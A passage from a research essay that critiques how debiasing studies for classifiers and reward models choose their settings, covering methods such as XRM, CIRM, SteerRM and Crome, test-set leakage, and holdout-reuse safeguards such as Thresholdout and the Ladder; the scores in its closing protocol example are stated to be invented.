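
To choose the settings, Pezeshki and colleagues take the pair of networks that ends with the most changed labels, on the theory that each change is evidence of a shortcut. They then put every example that at least one network gets wrong in one group and the remaining examples in another. This also works for validation data, so a method such as group DRO can use the inferred groups for both training and tuning. The table gives its worst-group accuracy, averaged over ten runs:

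| Dataset | Class labels only | Human group labels | Groups from XRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 67.3 | 86.5 | 88.1 |
| CelebA | 68.4 | 88.3 | 89.1 |
| MultiNLI (bias: negation words) | 68.6 | 73.4 | 72.1 |
| CivilComments (bias: mentions of demographic groups) | 66.6 | 73.8 | 72.2 |
| Colored MNIST | 9.9 | 10.1 | 69.7 |

On the first four datasets, XRM averages 80.4%, nearly matching the 80.5% with human labels. The gap is larger for two simpler methods that use the same groups, with XRM averaging 2.3 points behind human labels when the second stage reweights the groups and 4.8 points behind when it subsamples them. The Colored MNIST result is the most impressive because, without using the test domain, XRM achieves most of the improvement that oracle selection had shown was possible.

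Pezeshki and colleagues support the selection rule by showing that the number of changed labels correlates strongly with worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. That check uses the benchmark's group labels, so the rule isn't completely independent of them. But the same rule worked on datasets with quite different biases, so its success probably isn't specific to Waterbirds.

A more basic limit is that XRM assumes the easily learned feature is the spurious one. Pezeshki and colleagues tested this with four versions of Colored MNIST, in two pairs. Within each pair, the pooled training data are indistinguishable, but a different feature remains reliable in the test:

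| Agreement with the label in training | Reliable feature in the test | Ordinary training | XRM with group DRO | Using only the reliable feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Color 85%, shape 75% | Shape | 37 | 71 | 75 |
| Color 85%, shape 75% | Color | 85 | 57 | 85 |
| Color 75%, shape 85% | Shape | 67 | 82 | 85 |
| Color 75%, shape 85% | Color | 75 | 40 | 75 |

XRM wins when the reliable feature is shape, which is harder to learn, and loses when it is color. A selection rule that uses only the pooled training data would have the same information in both cases and could not choose correctly in both, so someone has to decide which feature should count.

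Any validation-based rule may also work poorly when exceptions are rare. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, kept the strong spurious correlation in their small validation sets, as would happen in many real applications. They found that having so few minority examples made tuning and model selection unreliable. With five such examples, for instance, accuracy on the group can only change in steps of 20 points. They tested group DRO and several other methods but not XRM, whose inferred validation groups would face the same shortage.

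### The case for a small labeled validation set

Defenders of tuning with group labels can reply that a small validation set takes little work to label. Someone who knows that backgrounds are a problem could label the backgrounds of 119 images in less than an hour. Liu and colleagues reduced the Waterbirds validation set to that size and still got a worst-group accuracy of 86.9%, although it fell to 76.0% when they halved the set again. On CelebA, 993 images were enough for 82.2%.

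Asking for such labels is also legitimate if researchers disclose it. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) chooses checkpoints by worst-group accuracy for all methods, including those that train without group labels, and defends this as a fair comparison. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) describes Just Train Twice as "validation-group-supervised" and lists it separately from unsupervised methods, so readers can see what supervision each method received.

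Withholding the group labels can make a comparison unfair in a different way. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) tunes Just Train Twice and Learning from Failure on average accuracy to avoid leaking group information, then reports higher worst-group accuracy for its own method, in which a human expert directs the corrections. The expert can use knowledge of the bias that the other two methods don't receive. Tuning on average accuracy also made both of those methods perform much worse in the experiments by Liu and colleagues.

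Pezeshki and colleagues object that using a labeled validation set defeats the purpose of discovering groups automatically. They add that anyone with such a set could use it to retrain a network's last layer, which already gives excellent worst-group accuracy.

Whatever the labels cost, someone has to suspect that the background matters before anyone can label 119 backgrounds, and by then the bias is known. Tuning on those labels selects the T and λ that work for backgrounds. The resulting 86.9% is a fair measure of how well Just Train Twice handles a bias its user has identified, but it doesn't predict how the same settings would handle a bias nobody has noticed. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that users still have to know about the spurious correlations and define the groups accordingly, and they leave open whether the method can work with the wrong groups or with none.

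## How reward model debiasing studies choose their models

Just Train Twice needed validation labels for a bias its user had already identified. Some methods for debiasing reward models also start from a list of known biases, while others are said to work without one. Researchers have to choose settings for both kinds, and the most convenient data for this are the public benchmarks on which they report their results.

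The RewardBench benchmark has 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response, and measures how often a reward model scores the better one higher. RM-Bench has responses in several styles. The better response has richer formatting in its Easy pairs, the worse one does in its Hard pairs, and the two are formatted alike in its Normal pairs. reWordBench edits the RewardBench pairs in ways that shouldn't change their meaning, such as paraphrasing them or adding irrelevant text.

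### How the methods work

Shinoda and colleagues edit a finished reward model without retraining it, a method they call CIRM. For each of five biases, they rank the model's neurons by how closely their activity tracks the amount of that feature in a response, and select the k neurons at each end of the ranking. They then fix the activity of these neurons at its median. If m(x) is their normal activity for input x and m* is the set of medians, the comparison of two responses changes from

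r(x₁, m(x₁)) − r(x₂, m(x₂))

to

r(x₁, m*) − r(x₂, m*)

so differences in those neurons no longer affect which response wins. A larger k means a stronger intervention.

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, also edit a finished model. They use a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks the model's internal activity into a large number of features, only a few of which are active at once. GPT-4.1 mini wrote 500 answers for them in two versions, one with Markdown formatting and one in plain text. For each feature, they computed the average difference μ between the two versions and the variability σ of that difference. After rescaling both to the range from 0 to 1, they ranked the features by

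score = μ / (σ + ε)

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. At test time, they set the K highest-ranked features to zero.

Ng and colleagues train a new model, CARD, which splits the internal representation of a text into one part that depends on a marker of the bias and another that doesn't. The reward model uses only the second part. The setting λ controls the penalty on any remaining dependence on the marker, and β controls how closely the representation must follow an assumed distribution.

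The other two methods change the training data and need no description of the bias. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) adds responses from other prompts. For each original pair, it draws two more pairs from elsewhere in the data, which gives four off-topic responses. It labels each original response as better than each off-topic one, which makes eight new pairs, and labels any two off-topic responses as a tie, which makes six more.

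This weakens shortcuts that nobody has listed. If the longer response wins 80% of the original pairs, a model that only counts words gets 80% of them right. Length doesn't help in the eight new pairs with a winner, because good and bad responses from any prompt are equally likely to be on either side. The model therefore gets (0.8 + 8 × 0.5)/9, or 53%, of all nine pairs with a winner right, and the ties penalize it further. The same arithmetic applies to emojis, bold text or any other property of a response that has nothing to do with the prompt.

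RRM covers a large family of unnamed biases, but not those that involve the prompt. Sycophancy depends on what the user said, so shuffling responses between prompts mostly doesn't test it. RRM could even strengthen a preference for repeating the prompt's words, because it always makes the on-topic response win, and an on-topic response usually shares more words with the prompt than an off-topic one does.

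Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, present a related method called Crome. They ask a language model what makes an answer to a given prompt good, then have it rewrite answers to be better or worse in one of those respects. These rewrites teach the reward model what should matter. To teach it what shouldn't, they attach pairs of answers to an unrelated prompt and label them as ties. The loss for a tie is

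−½ · [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)]

where Δ is the difference between the two scores. It is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they are two points apart.

### What each study chose, and on which data

| Method | Biases named | Settings and the data behind them | Relation to the test data | Baselines | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIRM | Length, paragraphs, overlap with the prompt, exclamation marks, bold text | Neurons, medians and k: 500 RewardBench pairs | Rest of RewardBench: same source, same biases. RM-Bench: different benchmark, also about style | Published settings | Single scores |
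| SteerRM | Markdown; politeness in a side experiment | Layers: chat logs. K = 10: data not stated | RM-Bench: different source, same bias | No strength to set | One result per model |
| CARD | A planted phrase; color and size in shoe reviews | β = 0.1 and λ = 3: data not stated | Same planted bias at other strengths | Penalty picked from five values for best performance | 8 |
| Crome | None | Type of tie: compared on RewardBench and reWordBench | Same benchmarks | Trained on the same preference data | 3 for the largest model, 1 for the others |

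"Not stated" doesn't mean anyone tuned on the test set. Ng and colleagues may have taken λ = 3 from an early trial on training data or used the first value they tried. Readers can't check how they chose it, and the same is true of λ in DBR.

Ng and colleagues give CRM, an earlier method that penalizes dependence on the bias, an unusual advantage when they compare it with CARD. They "treat it favorably" by giving it the penalty that performed best. They don't say which data they used to choose the penalty, but any leakage there would make CARD's lead look smaller. In the sycophancy experiment, they added "Yes, you are right." to training responses so that it usually appeared with the correct answer, and then varied how often it did so in the test. At the worst setting, CARD still led with 63% accuracy, compared with 54% for CRM and 47% for an ordinary reward model.

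However, the test varied only the strength of a bias whose marker CARD had received in training. The experiments did not test the theorem about biases without a marker. That theorem requires that several people label the data and that no spurious feature influences all of them. If every labeler likes long answers, the theorem gives no way to separate length from quality, and many labelers probably do prefer long answers.

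A method's measured gain can also change when a rival team retrains it. Liu and colleagues reported that RRM raised the RewardBench accuracy of a reward model built on Gemma-2-9B-IT from 80.61% to 84.15%, a gain of 3.5 points. When Srivastava and colleagues trained RRM on the same base model as a baseline for Crome, it gained only 1.3 points, from 81.22% to 82.54%. Differences in the training data or setup may explain this. Crome beats the retrained RRM by 5.3 points but the originally published RRM score by 3.7, over a quarter less.

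### Choosing Crome's training data on the test benchmarks

Crome makes the broadest claim of the four methods in the table, since its designers neither describe the biases to it nor edit them directly. They did use the test benchmarks to compare versions of the method, though. They tried the quality rewrites alone and with four kinds of ties:

- answers attached to unrelated prompts
- paraphrases of the same answer
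- bad answers rewritten to match the content of good ones
- an equal mix of the first and third kinds

Unrelated prompts did best on RewardBench and became the main method, while the rewritten answers did best on reWordBench.

Lucky runs had little to do with the result. Over three runs, the standard deviation of Crome's RewardBench accuracy was 0.09 points. If the five versions were equally good and varied this much, picking the best would add only about 0.1 points, and the lead was 5.3. Adding any of the four kinds of ties also beat using the quality rewrites alone, so the benefit of adding ties doesn't depend on picking the right version.

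It is harder to rule out that the chosen version suits RewardBench in particular, because the best version on RewardBench is not the best on reWordBench, even though reWordBench consists of edited RewardBench pairs. A benchmark with different prompts and biases could produce yet another ranking.

The shared pairs also complicate the evidence for robustness. These are the accuracies for the version of each model that compares two responses directly:

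| Model | Held-out training data | RewardBench | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.55 | 81.22 | 59.97 |
| RRM | 75.20 | 82.54 | 64.68 |
| Crome | 74.02 | 87.84 | 72.71 |

Crome leads RRM by 8.0 points on reWordBench, but it already led by 5.3 on the unedited pairs, so only the remaining 2.7 points are evidence that it is more robust to the edits. Most of the 5.3-point lead comes from RewardBench's safety and reasoning questions, where Crome leads by 12.4 and 7.1 points. The new training examples may have improved its judgments about safety and reasoning without protecting it against spurious features.

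The first column shows why researchers are drawn to selecting models on the benchmarks. Crome has the lowest accuracy of the three on held-out data from its own training source, so a team that selected models on that data would have rejected it. Teams that tuned on MNLI and tested on HANS faced the same problem.

The language model used to generate the rewrites also mattered. Crome beat RRM by 5.3 points on RewardBench with Gemini 2.0 Flash, but by only 2.6 with the weaker Gemma-3-27B-IT. This choice has nothing to do with any particular bias, yet it changed Crome's lead by more than RRM gained over ordinary training in the same study.

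Srivastava and colleagues don't report comparing the versions on other tasks, which makes results on those tasks useful here. On WildGuardTest, a set of harmful and harmless requests, they used each reward model to pick the best of 32 responses. Harmful requests succeeded 39.4% of the time with Crome, 41.7% with RRM and 42.1% with the ordinary model. The improvement matters in practice but is modest. They acknowledge that whether Crome generalizes to entirely new kinds of spurious features is still an open question.

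### What splitting RewardBench protects against

Shinoda and colleagues took more care than most to separate tuning from testing. They set aside 500 random RewardBench pairs as a validation set and reported results on the rest. They used the 500 pairs to find the neurons linked to each bias, compute the medians, and choose k. Seven candidate values of k for each of five biases gave 7⁵ = 16,807 possible combinations, and an automatic search tried 100 of them.

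Without the split, that search could have produced an impressive gain by chance. At an accuracy of 88%, the standard error on 500 pairs is 1.5 points, and the best of 100 independent tries would gain 3.6 points by luck. The real figure would be lower because all the combinations edit the same model and agree on most pairs. If any two of them typically disagreed on 2% of the pairs, and all were equally accurate, the best of 100 would still score about 1.1 points above average.

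The search didn't use the test pairs, so this luck doesn't carry over to them. The held-out gains were 0.17 points for GRM, the smaller of the two reward models, and 0.12 for FsfairX.

The gains are easier to understand as numbers of pairs. The reported percentages are consistent with a test set of 2,410 pairs and the subset sizes below. Each subset contains the pairs in which the better response has *less* of the feature, so a model biased toward the feature tends to get them wrong.

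| Pairs where the better response has less of the feature | Inferred number of pairs | Change in correct answers, GRM | Change in correct answers, FsfairX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 1,210 | +1 | +1 |
| Paragraphs | 279 | −3 | −2 |
| Overlap with the prompt | 257 | +1 | +2 |
| Exclamation marks | 97 | 0 | +1 |
| Bold text | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| All test pairs | 2,410 | +4 | +3 |

Shinoda and colleagues call the results for length, overlap and exclamation marks improvements, but a change of one or two answers is not evidence of improvement. The split worked as intended and showed that CIRM had almost no effect on RewardBench accuracy.

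The subset sizes also show that the validation set could offer little information for choosing some of the settings. If the better response has less bold text in only three of 2,410 test pairs, a random sample of 500 should contain about 0.6 such pairs on average. The search still had to set a k for bold text, and the result was 50 for GRM and 200 for FsfairX.

The split can't stop CIRM from being fitted to the five named biases. Shinoda and colleagues counted characters to find length neurons, and they used the same features to define the test subsets. A good result on these subsets would show that CIRM works on new examples of the biases it was built for. They included some of those biases because their own experiments showed that reward models use them.

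A random split also can't protect against fit to RewardBench, because a setting that happens to suit the data will look good on both parts, as on Kaggle. RM-Bench is a better check. GRM's overall accuracy there rose from 67.95% to 68.55%, while FsfairX's fell from 71.33% to 71.24%. On the Hard pairs, GRM gained 1.9 points and FsfairX lost 0.8. The search had chosen about 21,500 neurons for GRM but only 1,900 for FsfairX, and Shinoda and colleagues suggest that better tuning might help.

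They may have used the test data to make at least one choice. They also tried setting the neurons to zero, or copying their activity from one response to the other, and kept the medians because these did best "when evaluated on benchmarks for RMs". They don't say whether those benchmarks were the 500 validation pairs or the test data.

The two baselines ran with published settings, without the 100 tries that CIRM got. One subtracts a fixed penalty for each character, and the other estimates the effect of length by regression and removes it. The difference in tuning could have favored CIRM, but on FsfairX the baselines reached 89.67% and 90.08% on RewardBench, compared with 86.80% for CIRM. However, on pairs where the better response is longer, their accuracy fell by 1.7 points while CIRM's rose slightly. The main argument for CIRM is that it avoids this trade-off, but an intervention that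 changes almost nothing would also avoid it.

Language models trained on preferences labeled by the edited reward models provide more favorable evidence. Their length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses an AI judge, rose by 0.4 to 4.4 points in all four combinations of reward model and language model. This test is much less similar to the data used to choose k, but each result is a single score, and the simple length penalty gave a higher length-controlled win rate in all four cases.

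Shinoda and colleagues also ran an experiment that could have tested the method on an unknown bias, by leaving out the intervention for one bias at a time. But they reported only the overall quality of the resulting language models, not whether the reward model relied less on the omitted feature. They say it is unclear how well the method generalizes beyond the five biases, and that tuning on a small validation set could lead to overfitting.

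### Taking features from the test benchmark

An appendix to SteerRM comes closest among these studies to measuring leakage directly. In the main experiments, Sun and colleagues found the formatting features with synthetic answers. For one reward model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, they repeated the search with 500 pairs of Markdown and plain-text responses from RM-Bench, the benchmark they use for testing:

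| Source of the pairs | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 88.9 | 74.9 | 47.3 | 70.3 |
| Synthetic | 83.9 | 74.1 | 56.5 | 71.5 |
| RM-Bench | 82.0 | 74.4 | 60.5 | 72.3 |

On the Hard pairs, the gain was 13.2 points with features found using RM-Bench, the test benchmark, and 9.2 points with features found without it. If a team had reported the larger gain as general robustness to formatting, about 30% of it would have come from access to the benchmark. Sun and colleagues instead present the experiment as evidence that their method doesn't depend on synthetic data. Seven of the ten selected features were the same in both cases, which supports that reading too.

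The search used only the two styles, with no labels for which response was better, so the extra four points came from information about how formatting looks in RM-Bench, not from memorized answers. Development examples from the HANS templates would have leaked the same kind of information.

The four-point difference from changing three features was measured once, on one model, and could be partly luck, because small changes to the feature list can have large effects. When Sun and colleagues used 1,000 synthetic pairs instead of 500, nine of the ten features stayed the same, but the Hard gain fell from 9.2 to 6.8 points. With 100 pairs, it was 1.4. They describe results from 100 pairs upward as comparable, which is roughly true of the average but not of the Hard pairs.

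In the same experiment, 500 pairs scored best of the four numbers tried, and the main results also use 500, so the number could have been chosen for its score. The paper gives a different explanation. It says the researchers generated 1,000 pairs, removed the faulty ones and kept 125 in each of four subject areas to balance the set. K does not appear to have been chosen for its benchmark score either. They used K = 10, although K = 30 had the highest average on RM-Bench, about 72.1% compared with 71.5%. Choosing K on the benchmark would have increased the average gain by half, from 1.2 points to about 1.8.

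Tuning for the Hard pairs alone would be much worse. Sun and colleagues also tried a cruder method, which subtracts the average difference between Markdown and plain text from the model's activity. It raised Skywork's accuracy on Hard pairs from 47.3% to 81.5%, compared with 56.5% for SteerRM. But accuracy fell to 20.8% on Easy pairs and 54.0% on Normal pairs, so the model now mostly preferred plain text. As with the inverted random answers on VQA-CP, the method scored well on Hard pairs only because they reversed the bias.

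SteerRM avoids this extreme. Across six reward models, it gained 7.3 points on Hard pairs but lost 5.1 on Easy pairs and 1.0 on Normal pairs. The average over all pairs rose by about half a point, so it is more accurate to say that SteerRM reduces reliance on formatting than that it improves the reward model.

Sun and colleagues also report success against politeness, but only after creating new pairs that differed in politeness and searching for new features. This shows that someone who suspects politeness can reuse the procedure, but not that removing Markdown features protects against politeness. The test had only 200 examples, so the drop that SteerRM reversed, from 65.5% to 61.0%, amounts to nine answers.

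### Leakage through training data and leaderboards

Reward models are open to some kinds of leakage that barely existed for the older classifiers, such as leakage through reused preference data. Developers build new reward models from large collections of existing pairs and often start from someone else's finished model. Three of the six main models in the SteerRM study are connected to the same collection of 80,000 pairs. Skywork trained its model on it, and the developers of QRM and URM started from Skywork models. If such a collection contained prompts from RewardBench or RM-Bench, every model derived from it could inherit the contamination, and agreement among the three would be weaker evidence than it seems.

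Even slight contamination can matter. If a hypothetical model normally gets 85% of pairs right but has seen 5% of the test pairs and gets all of those right, its score rises by 0.75 points, several times CIRM's gain on RewardBench. Contamination would raise the scores of both the original model and its edited version, so it wouldn't necessarily inflate the gain from debiasing. It could even hide a gain, because a model that has memorized the right answer can get that pair right without a shortcut, which leaves less bias to remove.

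Choosing models from a leaderboard can favor contaminated ones because, as with pretrained networks, the model with the best score may be the one with the most exposure to the test. Shinoda and colleagues chose GRM and FsfairX because both models did well on RewardBench for their size, and then used RewardBench for tuning and testing. This choice doesn't favor CIRM over the original models, but the starting scores come from models selected on the same benchmark.

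Their results also suggest that a reward model's high benchmark rank poorly predicts how useful it is. INF, a 70-billion-parameter model that led RewardBench in December 2025, had the best overall accuracy on both RewardBench and RM-Bench. Yet language models trained on its preferences often scored lower on AlpacaEval and MT-Bench, another benchmark with an AI judge, than those trained with the much smaller debiased models.

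Synthetic training data can leak the direction of a bias even if it contains no benchmark prompts. The pairs that Sun and colleagues generated contrast Markdown with plain text, as the styles in RM-Bench do. This suits a method aimed at formatting, but it makes formatting a known bias. In the politeness experiment, GPT-4.1 mini wrote the polite phrases for the test. If it also wrote the pairs used to find the politeness features, as it did for Markdown, then those pairs contained much the same phrases as the test.

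With Crome, any such influence would be less direct. Srivastava and colleagues didn't train the main version on paraphrases or inserted text, which are among the edits in reWordBench. But they knew the edits in detail, because the benchmark was unpublished and they had to rebuild it from its description. They also tried paraphrases as one of the four kinds of ties, though they didn't choose that version. Because they knew reWordBench and had used it to compare versions, Crome's score on it doesn't show how Crome would perform on a bias that nobody had thought of, though none of this shows that they designed Crome around the benchmark.

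## Which selection practices give honest estimates for reward models

Crome's designers compared versions of their method on the benchmarks they reported, and this is a common pattern. In most of the cases so far, researchers tuned a method on data that revealed which way the test bias pointed. How much the method lost without that information varied widely:

| Case | What researchers tuned | What leaked | Size of the effect | What survived clean selection |
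|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debiased focal loss, HANS | Strength γ | HANS scores, apparently | 2.7 points | A gain of 7.4 points at the default γ |
| Self-debiased confidence regularization, PAWS | Annealing | Possibly PAWS scores | Not isolated | A loss of 5.7 points instead of a gain of 3.6 |
| Invariant risk minimization, Colored MNIST | 20 random settings | Accuracy on the test domain | 18.4 points | No gain |
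| Random-image penalty, VQA-CP | Strength λ | Overall test score | 4.2 points between λ = 5 and λ = 12 | Not measured |
| Just Train Twice, Waterbirds and CelebA | Training time and weights | Group labels for validation | 24 and 40 points of worst-group accuracy | Almost no average gain over 12 datasets |
| SteerRM, Hard pairs of RM-Bench | Features to remove | Formatting of the benchmark's own responses | 4.0 points | A gain of 9.2 points |
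| CIRM, RewardBench | Number of neurons | The benchmark's biases, but not its test pairs | Not measured | A gain of 0.1 to 0.2 points |

Performance fell most when researchers without the leaked information had to choose settings on validation data that contained the bias. It fell less for debiased focal loss and SteerRM, probably because their researchers had a workable setting without using such data. Reward models are also at risk of the larger drops, because the labels in their training data often favor the bias.

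### Seven practices compared

A team that wants to debias a reward model has at least seven ways to choose its settings or test the result:

| Practice | Assumption | What the number estimates | Cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution preference accuracy | New data have the same biases in the same direction | Agreement with more labels from the same source | A held-out split | Picks the setting that debiases least |
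| Rule fixed in advance | The rule suits biases its authors never tried | Nothing without a separate test | Any gain that tuning would have added | The authors kept the rule because it worked on known test sets |
| Settings from another dataset | Both datasets need about the same strength | Nothing without a separate test | Tuning on the other dataset | The scale differs, or the settings carry old leakage |
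| Planted biases | Natural biases respond like planted ones | Robustness to a cue of known strength | Writing and checking pairs, often retraining | The cue is unrealistically easy to learn |
| Leaving out one bias family at a time | A new bias is like a random draw from the listed families | Average gain on a family not used for tuning | Test pairs for several families | Too few families, or families that overlap |
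| Declared oracle selection with a query limit | Users will have labeled examples of the bias | Roughly the best result the settings allow on that bias | A labeled sample of the bias | Readers take it for robustness to unknown biases |
| Sealed test opened once | Nobody used the sealed biases to build or tune the method | Gain on the sealed biases | Test pairs that lose their value once opened | The team opens it again after a disappointing result |

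Data in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) show why in-distribution accuracy is a poor guide. In 2,500 pairs from a collection used to train many open reward models, annotators had chosen the response with list formatting 65.5% of the time when only one of the two used it. A reward model that ignores lists can't use this clue, so it will tend to score lower on held-out pairs from the same collection. Some of the preference for lists may be legitimate, since the preferences of the reward models in the study differed from people's in only about 15% of cases for lists, compared with more than half for jargon and vagueness. Held-out accuracy doesn't show whether a preference is justified or a shortcut. It is still useful for discarding broken runs, and it works better for methods designed around it, such as the mixture of experts that Honda and colleagues proposed.

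A rule fixed in advance avoids this problem, but the rule may itself have been learned from the benchmark used for testing. For example, the accepted practice is to train reward models for one epoch, but Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found in *RewardBench 2* that training for longer can help. A team that keeps to one epoch may therefore get a worse model. If the team trains for longer because of this finding, its RewardBench 2 score is no longer a clean test of that rule, because the rule was learned from the same benchmark.

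Reusing settings from another dataset has a similar weakness. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz discuss a proposal to choose settings on an external dataset, and warn that its validity depends on how closely the datasets are related. The penalty for learned-mixin +H varied 400-fold between datasets. Even on the same 500 validation pairs, Shinoda and colleagues edited about eleven times as many neurons in one reward model as in the other. Reusing a setting can also introduce leakage. For example, Utama and colleagues used a default penalty that Clark and colleagues had selected on HANS.

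Planting biases lets the team control what it tunes against. *RewardExplainer* (2026) describes a procedure that would be easy to adapt. It generates explanations of a reward model's preferences, keeps those that cite features seemingly unrelated to quality, and rewrites rejected responses to include such a feature while preserving their content. The resulting pairs are meant for retraining the reward model, but a team could also use them for validation.

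If the debiasing method has to find the bias in the training data, the team must plant it there as well. It could add a closing phrase to the chosen response in 80% of the training pairs, train the model, and test it on pairs where the rejected response has the phrase. It should also vary how often the phrase appears in the better response across tests. Ng and colleagues report the worst accuracy across all such frequencies, so good results at easy frequencies can't hide a failure at the hardest one. The team could also plant a second cue and leave it untreated to check whether the model has only switched shortcuts, as happened in the experiments by Ravichander and colleagues.

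Rewriting can introduce its own biases. If a language model adds jargon to a human answer, the new version also takes on the model's style. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore rewrite each response twice, first to add the feature and then to remove it, and compare the two rewrites, which share most of the rewriting model's style.

Leaving out one bias family at a time should work better for reward models than leaving out a domain did on Colored MNIST, because it removes only test pairs and the reward model still trains on all its data. If a method receives descriptions of the biases, the team must also withhold the description of the bias family being left out. For example, tuning CIRM without length means leaving the length neurons unchanged.

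Declared oracle selection is most useful for ruling methods out. If a team chooses the best of 20 settings by testing for sycophancy, and that setting still barely helps against sycophancy, a better selection rule is unlikely to make the method work.

A sealed test comes closest to measuring what readers usually want to know, but is hard to keep sealed. Malik and colleagues built about 70% of RewardBench 2 from unreleased prompts written by real users, and checked the benchmark for overlap with 20 widely used evaluations. Leading reward models scored about 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench. The drop doesn't prove that anyone had overfitted the original, because the new questions are deliberately harder and have four candidate responses instead of two. The new prompts were a sealed test only for models finished before their release, since developers of later models can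 select on them.

### Reusing a holdout set without overfitting it

Because opening a sealed test uses it up, computer scientists have looked for ways to get many answers from one holdout set. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, propose an algorithm called Thresholdout. The team never sees the holdout set. It submits a model, and the algorithm, which has a threshold T and a budget B, does the following:

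1. Compute the model's accuracy on the training set and on the holdout set.
2. If the two differ by less than T plus some random noise, report the training accuracy.
3. Otherwise, report the holdout accuracy with random noise added, and reduce B by 1.
4. Stop answering when B reaches 0.

Suppose T is 4 points. If a model scores 74% in training and 72% on the holdout set, the team usually sees 74% and learns only that the two scores roughly agree. If the training score is 80% instead, the team sees a number near 72% and loses one unit of budget. The noise hides the influence of any single holdout example, which makes it hard to fit a model to the holdout set.

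Dwork and colleagues tested this on data with random attributes and random labels, so there was no pattern to find. Each example had 10,000 attributes, and the training and holdout sets had 10,000 examples each. A simulated analyst kept the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then combined 500 of them into a classifier. The classifier scored over 63% on the holdout set, although its true accuracy was 50%.

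An attribute that passed the filter had a chance correlation of about 0.015 with the holdout labels. Adding up 500 of them gives a signal of 500 × 0.015 = 7.5 against noise of √500 = 22.4. That is about a third of a standard deviation, which accounts for the 63% accuracy. When the analyst had to use Thresholdout instead, the reported accuracy was correct to within about 4 points.

The number of questions Thresholdout can answer grows exponentially with the size of the holdout set, but only if few of them use up its budget. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) notes that the number of "bad" hypotheses Thresholdout can handle is at most quadratic in that size.

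In debiasing, a model's accuracy on ordinary data usually differs so much from its accuracy on a challenge set that nearly every question would use up some of the budget. A team could avoid this by collecting two samples of challenge pairs, one open and one hidden, and using the open one in place of the training set. The proof would still hold, because it doesn't depend on where the first estimate comes from.

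Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, designed a simpler safeguard for competition leaderboards. It has a margin η and works like this:

1. Compute the error of a new submission on the hidden labels.
2. If the error is lower than the best published one by more than η, publish it, rounded to a multiple of η.
3. Otherwise, publish the old best again.

If the margin is 1 point and the best error so far is 30%, a submission with 29.5% error changes nothing. One with 28.4% is shown as 28%, and the next must get below 27% to be shown at all. Contestants never see small fluctuations, so they can't learn from them.

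Blum and Hardt also give a version that calculates the margin from the submissions. The margin is the standard deviation of the per-example differences between two submissions, divided by √n. If two reward models disagreed on 4% of 500 pairs, the margin would be about 0.9 points.

They tested this version against an attack that requires no knowledge of the task. The attacker submits random labels many times, keeps the submissions with an error of at most 50%, and takes a majority vote among them. By a normal approximation, 1,000 submissions against 4,000 hidden labels would bring the apparent error down to about 39%, while the true error would stay at 50%. In their experiment, an ordinary leaderboard's error estimate was far too low, but the Ladder's was off by only a small amount. On 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle competition, the Ladder produced almost the same ranking as Kaggle had.

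Blum and Hardt suggest that their result may also explain why heavy reuse of test sets sometimes does little harm. Analysts who react only to clear improvements are effectively running the Ladder algorithm.

The simplest version keeps one best score per team, so it assumes that nobody has several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the test data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. On a public reward model benchmark, research groups that read each other's papers are in effect several accounts of the same contestant.

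### Why these safeguards don't cover a new bias family

Both guarantees assume that the holdout examples are independent draws from one distribution, and they cover the accuracy of scores only on that distribution. If the holdout set consists of pairs that test length bias, Thresholdout will estimate quite accurately how well each setting handles length. The team can then pick the setting that handles length best without any warning from the algorithm that the advantage is specific to length.

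In principle, someone could treat each bias family as one example and apply the same mathematics. Blum and Hardt bound the Ladder's error by a constant times

(log(k · n) / n)^(1/3)

for k submissions and n examples. With 20 submissions and six families, this is about 0.93 before the constant, on a scale where the largest possible error is 1. The bound is useless at that size, so a team with six families has to limit how often it looks at them.

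### A protocol with six bias families

The protocol below combines leaving out one family at a time with a sealed test. The scores are invented.

To prepare the tests, the team takes the five biases that Bharadwaj and colleagues studied (length, structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness) and adds overconfidence. For each bias, it makes 1,000 pairs of responses that differ mainly in that feature, and three people judge each pair. A reward model's score is the share of pairs where it agrees with the majority. This requires 18,000 judgments, which may cost more than the computing.

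Before dividing the families, the team checks whether they overlap. The padded answer in Bharadwaj and colleagues' example of length bias mentions "muscular fortification" and cortisol levels, so it contains jargon too. Tuning on such pairs would leak information about jargon, so the team keeps length and jargon together and assigns the rest at random. Length, jargon, structure and overconfidence become development families. Someone outside the team keeps the pairs for sycophancy and vagueness.

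*Selection.* The team lists 20 configurations of its method and 20 of ordinary training, which can vary in learning rate, number of epochs and regularization. It trains each with two seeds, making 80 selection runs. It discards configurations that lose more than 2 points on ordinary preference pairs, which helps exclude models that have merely reversed a bias. From each set of 20, it then picks the remaining configuration with the highest average over the four development families.

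The same 80 runs also provide a preview of how well the gain will carry over. The team repeats the selection with only three of the families and looks at the result on the fourth, for each family in turn:

| Gain over the tuned baseline | Length | Jargon | Structure | Overconfidence | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected on all four families | +8 | +4 | +6 | +1 | 4.8 |
| Selected on the other three | +7 | +1 | +3 | −3 | 2.0 |

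The first average falls by more than half when the family being tested has no influence on the choice. The gains in the second row have a standard deviation of about 4 points, which the team will need later.

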